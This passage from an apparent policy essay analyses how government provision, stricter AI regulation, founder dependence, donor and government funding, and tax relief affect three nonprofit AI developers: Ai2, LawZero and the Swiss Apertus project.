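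Direct government provision is the best test of crowding out. Apertus is the only one of the three cases that involves it, but there was no large Swiss nonprofit model for Apertus to replace. If Switzerland kept improving Apertus and a private charity then gave up on building something similar, that would support Weisbrod. Another useful test would be how Ai2 responded if the American government trained and published open models itself.

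### What stricter law would do

Stricter laws could increase or reduce demand for these organisations, depending on what they required. If governments made companies prove that an independent system was watching their AI agents, LawZero might gain many customers, but if each company had to do its own safety research, donors might decide that LawZero was less necessary.

Compliance costs would hurt small developers most. A rule that cost every developer $5 million a year would take a sixth of a $30 million budget, but OpenAI could use up $5 million in cash in about an hour. Rules that hold developers responsible for how people use their models would be especially hard on Ai2 and Apertus, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

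Transparency rules could help them instead. The Apertus developers designed their model around Swiss data protection law and the European Union's AI Act, and they removed data from websites that had asked AI companies not to crawl them. A rule requiring everyone to document their training data would add little work for the Apertus team, which has already done this, while its commercial rivals would have to change their practices.

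### Founders, donors and independence

Allen, Ai2's founder, died in 2018, and the institute was still publishing models eight years later. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, also stepped down in 2026, before the November releases. This is decent evidence that Ai2 doesn't need one particular leader, but weaker evidence that it could have managed without Allen's money, and few founders can leave billions of dollars behind.

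LawZero depends much more on one person. Bengio was its president and scientific director at the launch, its research follows his ideas, and he founded Mila, the institute where it began. His reputation probably helped it get the public grant too. In January 2026 LawZero (2026) appointed a board chaired by Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. By then LawZero's donors included the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2026). If Bengio left, the board might struggle to find a successor who believes in Scientist AI and whom governments trust as much.

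LawZero has replaced some of its dependence on donors with dependence on governments. It said in 2025 that it had chosen the nonprofit form to be "insulated from market and government pressures". The form protects it from shareholders, but not from a funder whose grant, if paid in full, would make up about 86 percent of all the money it is known to have raised. Canada and Germany may never interfere, but LawZero would risk its funding if it published something that embarrassed both of them just before a renewal.

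Apertus has no single founder to lose, and many people at several institutions know how it works. But it depends on the Swiss federal budget and on access to one public supercomputer.

Ai2's commercial funders also have their own interests. Nvidia sells processors for training open models, and Google's cloud credits, which were about a quarter of its contribution to the climate project, are only useful on Google's computers. These companies can't take Ai2's profits or elect its board, but they can decide which of its projects to pay for.

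Tax relief does little to help Ai2, LawZero or Apertus. Ai2 and LawZero spend their gifts on research and have hardly any profit to tax. A rich person who donates directly may get a deduction, but a foundation's grant to LawZero doesn't create a new one, because the foundation's donors got their tax relief when they funded it. Google could deduct $5 million as an ordinary business expense if it paid its own engineers to do the climate work, so the charitable deduction gives it little extra reason to pay Ai2. Governments get no tax relief for their grants, and taxing the Swiss universities would mostly move public money from one account to another.
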